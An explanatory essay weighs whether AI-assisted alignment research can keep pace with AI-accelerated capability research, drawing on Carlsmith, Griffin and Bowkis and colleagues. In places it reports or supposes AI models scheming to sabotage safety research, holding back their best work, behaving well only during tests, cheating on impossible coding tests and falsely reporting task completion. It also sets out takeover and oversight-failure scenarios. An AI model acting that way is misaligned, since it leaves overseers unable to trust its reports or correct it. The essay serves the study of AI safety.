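# Can AI-driven safety progress outpace AI-driven capability progress?

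## The two feedback loops and what it means for one to outpace the other

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. AI capability research aims to make these systems stronger. Both consist largely of reading, reasoning, writing code and running experiments on computers, and AI systems now do a good part of that work. So AI can help build stronger AI and help make it safe. Whether its help with safety can keep up with its help with capability became a practical question around 2025, when AI systems began to write and run code on their own.

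### How AI labour feeds back into AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI development into research science and research engineering. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and gather data. AI systems took over engineering work first. Companies often give a new model to their own staff before releasing it publicly, and the staff use it to build the next one. Models also filter training data and grade the output of other models. One company employee at the workshop had used AI tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he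 could have built alone.

AI can come to do a very large share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. People still chose most of the goals and judged which results to trust.

In the capability loop, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which produces still more capable AI. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the researcher Carl Shulman, explains why such a loop might accelerate. Shulman used computer chips as his example because good historical data exist for them. Over a period in which computing power per dollar rose a million-fold, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A million-fold is about twenty doublings and 18-fold is a little over four, so each doubling of effort produced between four and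 five doublings of performance. If AI systems do the research, twice the computing power runs twice as many AI workers. One doubling of performance then doubles the labour, but the next requires only about a fifth of a doubling in labour, so it arrives sooner. The argument holds only as long as AI labour and computing power can substitute for everything the research needs. As Shulman acknowledged, any input that stays scarce will slow the loop down.

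He expected the loop to take effect first in software, because a better training method works at once on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. His rough threshold was the point where AI contributes about as much as the researchers do, raising their output by 50% or 100%. A 0.1% gain would not start the loop, but at the threshold a doubling of effective computing power that used to take eight months might take four, and the stronger systems that result would give a larger boost in the next round. An AI system can reach this point while it is still worse than people at many things, since a company can cheaply run thousands of copies of it.

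The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form of this process in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion". The experts at the Georgetown workshop agreed that something like it is possible but not that it is likely, and some expected AI's contribution to research to level off well before that point.

### The frontier and the range

Shulman also described a safety loop. In the second part of his interview with Patel, he suggested that if early systems turn out not to have hostile motives, developers could use them to build slightly better systems safely, and to improve the tests and "neural lie detectors" used to examine the next ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits Shulman with the idea of comparing the two loops, and built a general account around it in his essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025). (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, but speaks only for himself in the essay's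 series.) In the safety loop, AI that is safe to use improves safety work, which makes stronger AI safe to use.

A developer can drive the capability loop with any AI system that does useful work, but the safety loop requires what Carlsmith calls safe access. This means that the developer can use the system's labour without serious risk that the system causes harm or corrupts the work.

The account rests on two quantities, which Carlsmith introduced in the preceding essay of the series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's capability frontier is the capability level of the strongest AI system it has built. Its safety range is the highest capability level that it knows how to make safe. If C(t) is the frontier at time t and S(t) is the range, the condition for safety is

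C(t) ≤ S(t), at every time t.

The words "at every time" matter because a developer that loses control of a system may get no chance to correct the mistake. The formula makes two simplifications. It puts capability on a single scale, although real systems are strong at some things and weak at others. It also treats "safe" as yes-or-no, although in practice someone has to pick a standard, such as a maximum probability of failure. Carlsmith acknowledges both simplifications and thinks the model works whatever standard one picks.

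Three abilities determine whether the condition holds. Carlsmith calls them security factors, and AI labour could improve each of them.

1. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It raises S. One example is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research on making AI behave as intended. At Anthropic, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and their best method did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.
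2. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. It tells the developer where C and S lie. AI systems could design and run tests of new models, or forecast their effects. Carlsmith thinks forecasting especially promising, because it gives concrete, numerical feedback both for training an AI forecaster and for grading it.
3. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop capability development when safety requires it. It holds C down. AI labour could help to develop monitoring mechanisms built into computer chips, with which rival developers could check that an agreed slowdown is real.

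Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the expedition's ability to stand still until the way is clear. Safety progress does little good if either risk evaluation or capability restraint is missing.

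### Outpacing and restraining

The safety loop can keep the frontier inside the safety range in two ways. Carlsmith calls the first outpacing, where AI labour expands the range so quickly that the frontier never catches up with it, even with capability research at full speed. The second is restraining, where AI labour strengthens risk evaluation and capability restraint enough for developers to hold the frontier back when they need to. A developer can combine the two.

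Restraining has a drawback, which Carlsmith notes in a footnote. If developers stop building stronger systems, safety researchers stop getting stronger AI help, and the feedback part of the safety loop stalls. Suppose a developer pauses with a system at level 5. Its safety researchers can run more copies of that system for longer and learn to get better work out of it, which may well push the safety range up to 6 or 7. But the AI they use stays at level 5 until the developer builds level 6. With outpacing, each new level brings better AI researchers and new danger at the same time.

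The timing of a pause matters because a pause mostly gives developers more time with whatever AI help exists when it starts. Carlsmith therefore describes a "sweet spot" in which the strongest AI systems can radically improve the security factors but still have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A developer that pauses earlier has only weak assistants, while one that pauses later must work with systems that could take over and rely on them choosing not to. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, can extend the sweet spot by raising the capability level at which AI could take over, and AI labour can improve those precautions. Carlsmith does not claim that the sweet spot certainly exists or would last long, and he is not sure that developers should save their restraint for it. Early practice at slowing down could make later slowdowns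 easier, and he grants that people are right to doubt a plan to race ahead and stop only at the last moment before AI becomes too dangerous.

### What "faster" can mean

Safety progress outpaces capability progress if developers solve alignment for a given capability level before a system of that level exists. Comparing the speed of the two kinds of research can't settle whether this will happen, because there is no common measure of research progress. A hundred good papers on alignment and a hundred on capability do not amount to equal progress, and safety might require far more research than capability does, or far less. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether AI can automate alignment research "as fast as" capability research, then withdraws that phrase in a footnote.

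One can restate the safety condition to make this plain. For any capability level x, let T_S(x) be the date on which the developer learns how to make level x safe, and let T_C(x) be the date on which it builds a system of level x. The condition becomes

T_S(x) ≤ T_C(x), for every level x that the developer builds.

Both sides are dates, so the comparison makes sense even though the research behind them has no common unit.

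Whether safety work finishes in time depends as much on the difficulty of the safety problem as on the speed of the work, and nobody knows the difficulty in advance. Suppose that, without AI help, capability researchers would take two years to reach the next level and safety researchers would take ten years to make it safe. If AI makes capability work three times faster and safety work ten times faster, the system arrives after eight months and the safety method after twelve, so safety is late despite its much larger speed-up. If the safety problem would have taken only one year without AI, doubling the speed of safety work would be enough to solve it in six months, two months before the system arrives.

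The slopes of C and S are no better guide, because the capability scale is a convention. Stretching the scale between levels 7 and 9 makes any line through that range look steeper, even though actual progress is the same. The order of the dates stays the same however the scale is drawn. Griffin adds that if AI capability jumps quickly, success may be fairly discrete, meaning the developer either has a solution for the new level when it arrives or does not.

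### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a more basic criticism in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He thought the essay mapped the debate about using AI for safety well, but that patterns in a debate mostly reflect social dynamics and are only loosely connected to how future AI systems will behave. His main example was the essay's closing list of objections: people will be unable to judge whether AI's safety work is any good, AI systems will sabotage that work, and systems strong enough to help will be strong enough to take over. Wentworth agreed that people's objections cluster this way, but he saw no reason to expect actual failures to do the same. He wanted a list of the main ways the strategy might fail.

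He accepted a single scale of capability in a toy model but found the safety range harder to define. It could mean the strongest system a company could handle if it did everything right, or the strongest it could handle given how companies really coordinate their own people, and the gap between these may be very big. He also asked whose frontier and range the model describes, because each developer has its own pair and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Finally, he doubted that the frontier and the range should be treated as separate quantities, since they are far from independent and one could equally describe the situation by their average and their difference.

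Carlsmith conceded that the essay risked being too anchored on the existing debate, and that failure modes are usually a better frame than objections. But he considered the point about objections a matter of word choice, and asked which substantive considerations or mistakes Wentworth had in mind. He answered the other criticisms by saying that his earlier essay had already named several of these complications, including that there are multiple developers and that being able to build a system safely is different from actually doing so. He had tried richer schemes and preferred the simple one. He found it natural to say that risk grows with capability and that the ability to make AI safe has to keep up, and he did not see what the average and the difference would add.

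Wentworth has a good point about independence, and Carlsmith's own footnote about stalled feedback supports it. If holding back the frontier also slows the growth of the range, the two are linked. Safety does depend on the difference, S minus C. Treating S and C as separate lines is still useful for asking how a particular action changes that difference, though most actions move both lines.

With more than one developer, C(t) ≤ S(t) has to hold for each of them, so one company's excellent safety range gives no protection against a rival whose capabilities exceed the rival's own range. The company can raise the rival's range by sharing its methods. Slowing down alone is less reliable, because it may give the rival the lead. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, and that it would expect to slow or pause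 if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

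## The case that the safety loop can keep pace

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI for more of their safety work as AI improves. Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI testing organisation METR, noted this in an October 2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The argument for these plans is that if AI can speed up capability research, it can do safety research too. People can first automate the safety research they can check by experiment or proof, then use the results to automate the rest. Each generation of AI only has to make the next one safe, and many modest improvements can add up without one decisive breakthrough.

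### OpenAI's superalignment plan

OpenAI built a research team around most of these ideas in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it help align stronger and stronger systems.

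They also described how they would come to trust it. AI systems would help people judge work they find hard to judge alone. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

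The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported a different account from half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never got anything close to the promised share, and that company leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

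This is weak evidence about whether automated alignment research works, because the models of the time could do very little research on their own. But it is a reason to worry about whether the company will pay for that research, which the plan also requires.

### Using the same labour for safety

OpenAI still holds the basic view. In September 2026 it wrote, in *Research acceleration*, that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and it aims to have such a system by March 2028. The claim is most convincing for engineering, which safety and capability research largely share. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that by the end of the year Claude wrote almost all of it and did most of the work of reading transcripts for signs of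 misbehaviour.

Carlsmith argues that safety researchers can hardly do without AI labour. If fast and plentiful AI labour drives capability research while safety research depends on a small number of people, frontier capabilities will probably move beyond the safety range, unless the safety problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back for a long time. He calls AI labour both the most powerful and the most dangerous tool in the toolbox. Some critics reply that nobody can use it safely until people have largely solved alignment, an objection discussed in the next section.

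Even if Carlsmith is right that safety researchers should use AI, it may help them less than it helps capability researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises this as an open question. Carlsmith also worries that AI may gain the skills needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capability research. Leike describes an informal poll from late 2025 in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output rises in proportion to staff, the tools made each person about 11% to 33% more productive. This is a useful gain, but a small one for a plan that relies on AI to do most of the work. Models have improved a great deal since that poll.

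### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the fullest version of the optimistic argument. He aims for a milestone he calls an "alignment MVP", meaning AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He borrows the business term "minimum viable product" from Leike.

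Building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself meet the definition. So if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build an alignment MVP and then finish faster with its help. Carlsmith believes an alignment MVP is much easier to build, because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. The definition alone does not prove this, since nearly all the difficulty could lie in safely automating top-level research.

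To build an alignment MVP, developers have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, both to train the AI and to decide whether to believe what it produces. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

- In "number-go-up" work, researchers look at whether a measurement improved. Capability research has plenty of these measurements, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In "normal science", such as biology or physics, the questions are less crisp. Was the experiment a good one? Does the explanation predict the next result? Still, experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and experts usually come to agree.
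- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think about the work and argue over it, and they often go on disagreeing.

A lot of alignment research is normal science. Researchers have shown, for instance, that language models trained to write insecure code become misaligned, and have tested whether auditors can find objectives deliberately hidden in a model. These experimenters have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine and alter every part of what they study and repeat experiments at computer speed. They also often need much less computing power than capability researchers do. But some alignment work is conceptual, such as describing dangers that no system can yet display and writing safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to build or use.

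Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part first, then using much of it to find out how far people can trust AI with the conceptual part. Several of his suggested experiments compare AI-assisted judgement with a known answer. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use that AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people catch them. They could also train an AI only on data up to a set date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

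He would also study how AI behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how far to trust it on level 3.

All this depends on extrapolating from cases where people know the answer to cases where they don't. Researchers often do this successfully, but it goes wrong if the AI behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is able to check. Carlsmith accepts that the level-3 method does not work on an AI that is scheming, meaning one that strategically pursues a hidden objective. He also has to assume that people can build the first alignment MVP without large conceptual advances. He is "cautiously optimistic" about this because people might build an AI that does physics without first making much progress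 in physics. If he is wrong, the plan becomes circular, since developers would need an alignment MVP's help to build one.

Leike reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise AI on hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and made little progress without really knowing why. He does not think this is fatal, because researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and an AI with poor judgement about what is worth trying can make up for it by trying many things and replicating the most interesting results. A reader of his post objected that science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different ones, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, tend to make the same ones. This is a serious problem for replication in particular, since a thousand reruns by copies of the same model could all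 agree and be wrong.

### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith drew up his own list of ways to fail. Some of them would stop developers from getting an alignment MVP at all:

- The AI is not yet good enough at research. Carlsmith expects this to change before the worst danger arrives, because an AI able to seize control would probably also be able to do top-level alignment research.
- The AI is good enough, but people can't evaluate its work well enough to get good research out of it. It may play to their biases, cheat on the tests, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.
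- Alignment is a young field, so there are too few examples of good work to train on and too few experts to give feedback.
- Developers do not put in the tedious work of building the tools, interfaces and training that the task requires.
- The AI schemes, and sabotages the research or holds back its best work.

Developers who do have one could still fail because they have too little time before an intelligence explosion overtakes them, or because they spend too little computing power and staff on the work, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI did on a smaller scale in 2023. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough.

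Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capability research has several of the same problems. An AI that cheats on coding tests slows down the capability loop too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. They also want to automate biology and other sciences that are about as hard to evaluate as empirical alignment research. But they may focus on automating AI research first and solve the harder evaluation problems too late. And while a company can rerun a capability experiment that failed because of a bad evaluation, it may not get a second try after trusting a flawed safety case.

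### One generation at a time

Leike argues that today's researchers do not have to align a superintelligence, which even optimists concede might be extremely difficult. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can read and understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field. He expects such a model to emerge from many incremental improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve along with it.

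Some evidence suggests that alignment can improve between model generations. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another scores the result. By this measure, Leike reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a lot more aligned in September 2025 than the company's models had been in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. A weaker model can also help align a stronger one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to perfect alignment scores in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

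The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what their models produce. Once they no longer can, improving alignment will feel more like chasing a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust.

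Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also considered the possibility that well-aligned models might instead find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. It said it was "least certain about" how alignment would turn out under full recursive self-improvement.

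Suppose that each new generation of AI has a chance r of a serious flaw that nobody notices, and that reaching superintelligence takes n generations. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting there without such a flaw is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about 67% when r is 2% and n is 20. Making each step half as large doubles the number of steps, so it helps only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half. That is plausible if the danger comes mainly from sudden jumps that surprise researchers, but much less plausible if it comes from a blind spot that each model passes on to the next, because smaller steps would not remove it.

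### Many modest improvements

Some writers on AI safety have looked for a "pivotal act", a single action that the first powerful AI systems could take to drastically improve humanity's chances. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected this approach in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that risk could fall greatly without any one act being pivotal, and that searching for one leads to unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should do. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch made a similar case for many acts by many people and institutions. He wrote that this takes more coordination but may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

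Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and AI labour could provide many of the small measures involved. Besides doing alignment research, AI could find and fix security holes that an escaped system might exploit, watch for rogue AI activity, or speed up development of vaccines and cheap diagnostic tests against engineered diseases. It could also help rivals negotiate agreements to slow down. These measures would be worth having even if they worked imperfectly.

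In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak reached the same conclusion by a different argument. He wrote that there is no single brilliant idea for an AI scientist to discover, and that safety will take defence in depth, with several imperfect layers of protection. Such layers can be very effective if they fail in different ways. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss only 0.1%. If all three depend on the same model's judgement, though, their errors may be correlated, and they may miss nearly the same 10%.

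If safety does advance through many modest improvements, AI is well suited to the work. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the whole field of AI research arrive years apart, that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that this is the sort of work Claude now does best. But this is just as true of capability research, which is the main subject of Anthropic's argument. At most it gives safety researchers parity, so they still need some other advantage if they started out behind.

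### What the case assumes

The optimistic case requires safety work people can check, AI labour they can trust, and enough time to use it. Better checking can partly make up for missing trust. Carlsmith thinks developers might get useful empirical research even from scheming AI if they could verify all of its work, overcome its attempts to hold back, and remove its opportunities to do harm. He finds this option frightening and would accept it only temporarily, to get enough alignment research done to rule out scheming afterwards.

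Cotra said that people slow their own progress if they check everything the AI does, but hand AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. She regards working out when to rely on AI output as a crucial step. A company that worries about its rivals will be tempted to check less. According to the published summary of her interview, no company had made a quantitative commitment about how much AI labour it would move to safety once AI research was largely automated.

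In the statement describing its automated safety researcher, OpenAI also said it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research estimates that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if governments had the political will to coordinate and developers invested heavily in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", though a 7% chance of existential catastrophe is still enormous.

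Carlsmith also argues for automated alignment research by comparing it with the alternatives. Developers could do without it if alignment proved easy, if powerful AI took a long time to arrive, or if the world agreed to a long pause. They might also use AI to develop whole brain emulation, which simulates human brains in detail on computers, and let the emulated people do the research. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these, and he expects developers to need extra time even if automation succeeds.

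## The case that the capability loop wins by default

Pessimists about this plan usually accept that AI can do a lot of research. They expect the same AI labour to advance capability more than safety, because capability researchers can check their results more easily and can recover from their mistakes. On this view, the capability loop wins unless developers or governments deliberately hold it back, and it could win even if every AI system were trying to help.

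### Unequal feedback

Researchers often have to choose between a direct test and a safe one. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may give results that don't hold in people. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin argues that this tradeoff could be much harsher for alignment research than for capability research.

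A company that wants an economically productive AI could train it to maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real trading wallet, or a whole company by any legal means. The virtual wallet puts no money at risk but is the least direct test of the skill. The real wallet is a more direct test and can lose money, while the company's value is the most direct test and carries large financial and legal risks. But the risk rises gradually across these options, and even the last might give an irresponsible company some useful feedback.

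Vaguer work can also get feedback of this kind. Nobody can grade a document about company culture very precisely, but a company can see what happens to its profits afterwards. A research idea that is hard to judge in advance will eventually either raise benchmark scores or not. Griffin claims only that the feedback itself does little harm. He does not claim that automating capability research is safe, since it could produce a misaligned system.

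Testing alignment directly would mean deploying a superintelligence that might be misaligned, seeing whether a catastrophe follows, and then fixing the model. The safe substitutes are weak. For example, if developers reward an AI for alignment research that impresses human evaluators, they may get research that only looks good. Griffin concludes that if alignment remains harder to test than capabilities throughout recursive self-improvement, automated alignment research could fail even though the alignment problem was solvable in principle.

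Mistakes also do more harm in safety research, since a company can rerun a failed capability experiment but may not get a second try after trusting a flawed safety case. This would matter even if the two kinds of research were equally hard to check. A failure in capability research would also give safety researchers some extra time.

One reply is that alignment researchers do get many tries, because developers improve their models in small steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that new models need so much capital that no single one will give its owner a decisive advantage. Griffin himself lists whether progress is continuous as one of the disagreements behind the dispute. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can see most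 kinds of failure while the consequences are still small enough to survive.

Small steps help much less with an AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to take over, because that failure has no small version to learn from. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would pass up such a chance, but he argues that people can often predict situations they have never observed. He can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. So a critic has to explain why a real chance at takeover would change an AI's behaviour in a way that earlier evidence fails to predict. One explanation is that the AI recognises tests and behaves well only during them, which Carlsmith calls a crucial issue. His example also relies on a lifetime of experience with people like Bob, and nobody has such experience with AI systems much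 more capable than people.

Researchers do have safe feedback for some parts of alignment. People could already measure all ten failures that Anthropic's automated researchers reduced in August 2026. Griffin asks how much we can learn about hard-to-measure goals from success on measurable ones.

Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. In an approach that Anthropic's alignment researchers call "Bumpers", developers align early human-level AI by trial and error, without first reaching a deep theoretical understanding. The researchers acknowledge that using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with a safe model or with one that has learned to hide the problem. Carlsmith replies that training a model on a test is very different from using the test only to check the result.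 Keeping some tests out of training slows the problem but does not remove it, because a developer who discards every model that fails a test is still selecting for models that pass.

### Errors that nobody notices

Griffin's colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worked out in more detail how automated alignment research could go wrong when nobody, human or AI, intends any harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a developer that builds a sequence of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. Agent N works with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1. At the end they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates

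P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The developer hopes each step is small enough for one agent to cope with the problems of the next. The whole chain depends on the first agent, Agent 0, not scheming. If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

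Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody has noticed, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned agent believing it to be safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developer would know the plan had failed and could stop.

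They expect such errors because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. The difficult tasks are more like deciding what a body of research implies, and two of them matter most for a safety assessment.

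The first difficulty is measurement. Developers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they study proxies. They test its honesty, examine its internal workings, or run experiments on weaker models deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a result on the proxy reveals about the real system. Even routine work requires judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model did.

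The second is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and that before the tests people thought scheming and honesty equally likely. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is scheming is only about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass all of them. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then

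(0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰) / (1.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 9%.

Adding a thousand more papers with the same assumption would still leave it at about 9%. The assessment would be far too confident even if every paper described its own experiment correctly. The pattern of shared assumptions is also hard to find, because papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent, and the pattern can change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

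Human scientists make the same kinds of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They corrected the mistake because experiments kept contradicting it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their mistakes less reliably. Alignment researchers may discover a mistake only when a misaligned AI is deployed.

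Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Developers train AI on human approval. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
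- Agents with the same weights, training data and training methods are likely to share their mistakes, more than a group of human researchers would.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to spot.
- A method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow, in which case no human can find the flaw.

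Some of this is already visible. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Both results, from the first half of 2026, show how models behave in an extreme case, when honest success is impossible, and people caught these errors. The worry is about errors that people don't catch, and Bowkis and colleagues have no estimate of how common those would be.

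The problem grows once agents also design the measurements. At present, people usually decide what to measure, and agents try to improve the score. If an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, every later study that uses it inherits the flaw.

Carlsmith's essay, written a year earlier, responds to part of this. An alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, and he thinks people with AI help can evaluate work at that level much more easily than superhuman research. They can also examine how the AI produced the work. Readers of a string theory textbook similarly rely on the authors' reputations and peer review as well as their own understanding. For an AI, the equivalent evidence would come from tools that reveal what it is trying to do, and from experiments like Carlsmith's with physics problems of increasing difficulty.

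Bowkis and colleagues consider both kinds of help and find a gap in each. Developers who want an agent that can design good tests of honesty might train it to predict the results of existing tests, because those predictions are easy to grade. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training teaches the agent the wrong thing, and the developers can't tell because they can't grade the task they care about.

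Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim and a human judges only the step that decides the argument. This suits a chain of logic, where one false step is enough to refute the conclusion. But a safety assessment draws on many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and no existing method has a good way to combine judgements about each piece into an overall one.

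Carlsmith concedes that the different kinds of evidence must be combined and that this is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that the first alignment MVP will not need much new work of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues do not give up on automation either, and they propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One AI could hide errors in a collection of papers while people with AI assistance try to find them, which would show which kinds of error get past review. An agent could also replace a huge body of research with a few new, very informative studies that people could check properly. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much had been lost.

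### Alignment first

Some critics think that using AI for this work at all gets things in the wrong order. In *The Compendium*, a 2024 overview of the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues say that people must align AI before they can use it safely and effectively. They argue that a plan in which each model helps to align the next has an "ordering error" and "never pays the cost of alignment", because the problem is supposed to get solved at some point but no one explains how.

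Human review may not fix the plan, because of the trade-off Cotra described between checking the work and keeping the speed. Leahy and colleagues think the problem requires Nobel-worthy breakthroughs and very large investments, and that current safety work is not on track to solve it.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went further. As of early 2024, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Since this would probably take a long time, it would require something like a sustained global pause in AI development.

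Carlsmith replies that AI already does useful alignment work without a solution to alignment. It grades model outputs during training, labels parts of neural networks, and reads models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. He also thinks people can safely use AI that is not fully aligned, for instance if it is not scheming. A later section examines whether that will hold for much stronger models.

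Another argument for doing alignment first is that superintelligence, like a rocket, involves such extreme forces that its builders have to understand it very well. Carlsmith agrees that building it safely probably requires deep understanding. But he points out that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly from ideas they could test by experiment or mathematics, and he thinks a lot of the understanding needed here could come the same way. He adds that humans may not need this understanding themselves if AI systems do the building.

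Carlsmith also asks people who want to wait for enhanced humans why those humans would do better if AI researchers as good as the best human experts could not solve alignment. He accepts that enhanced humans would have a real advantage, since they would probably have human values from the start, but they would take a long time to arrive. He is pessimistic about keeping up a long global pause, so he thinks anyone who proposes to do without AI labour should face a heavy burden of proof.

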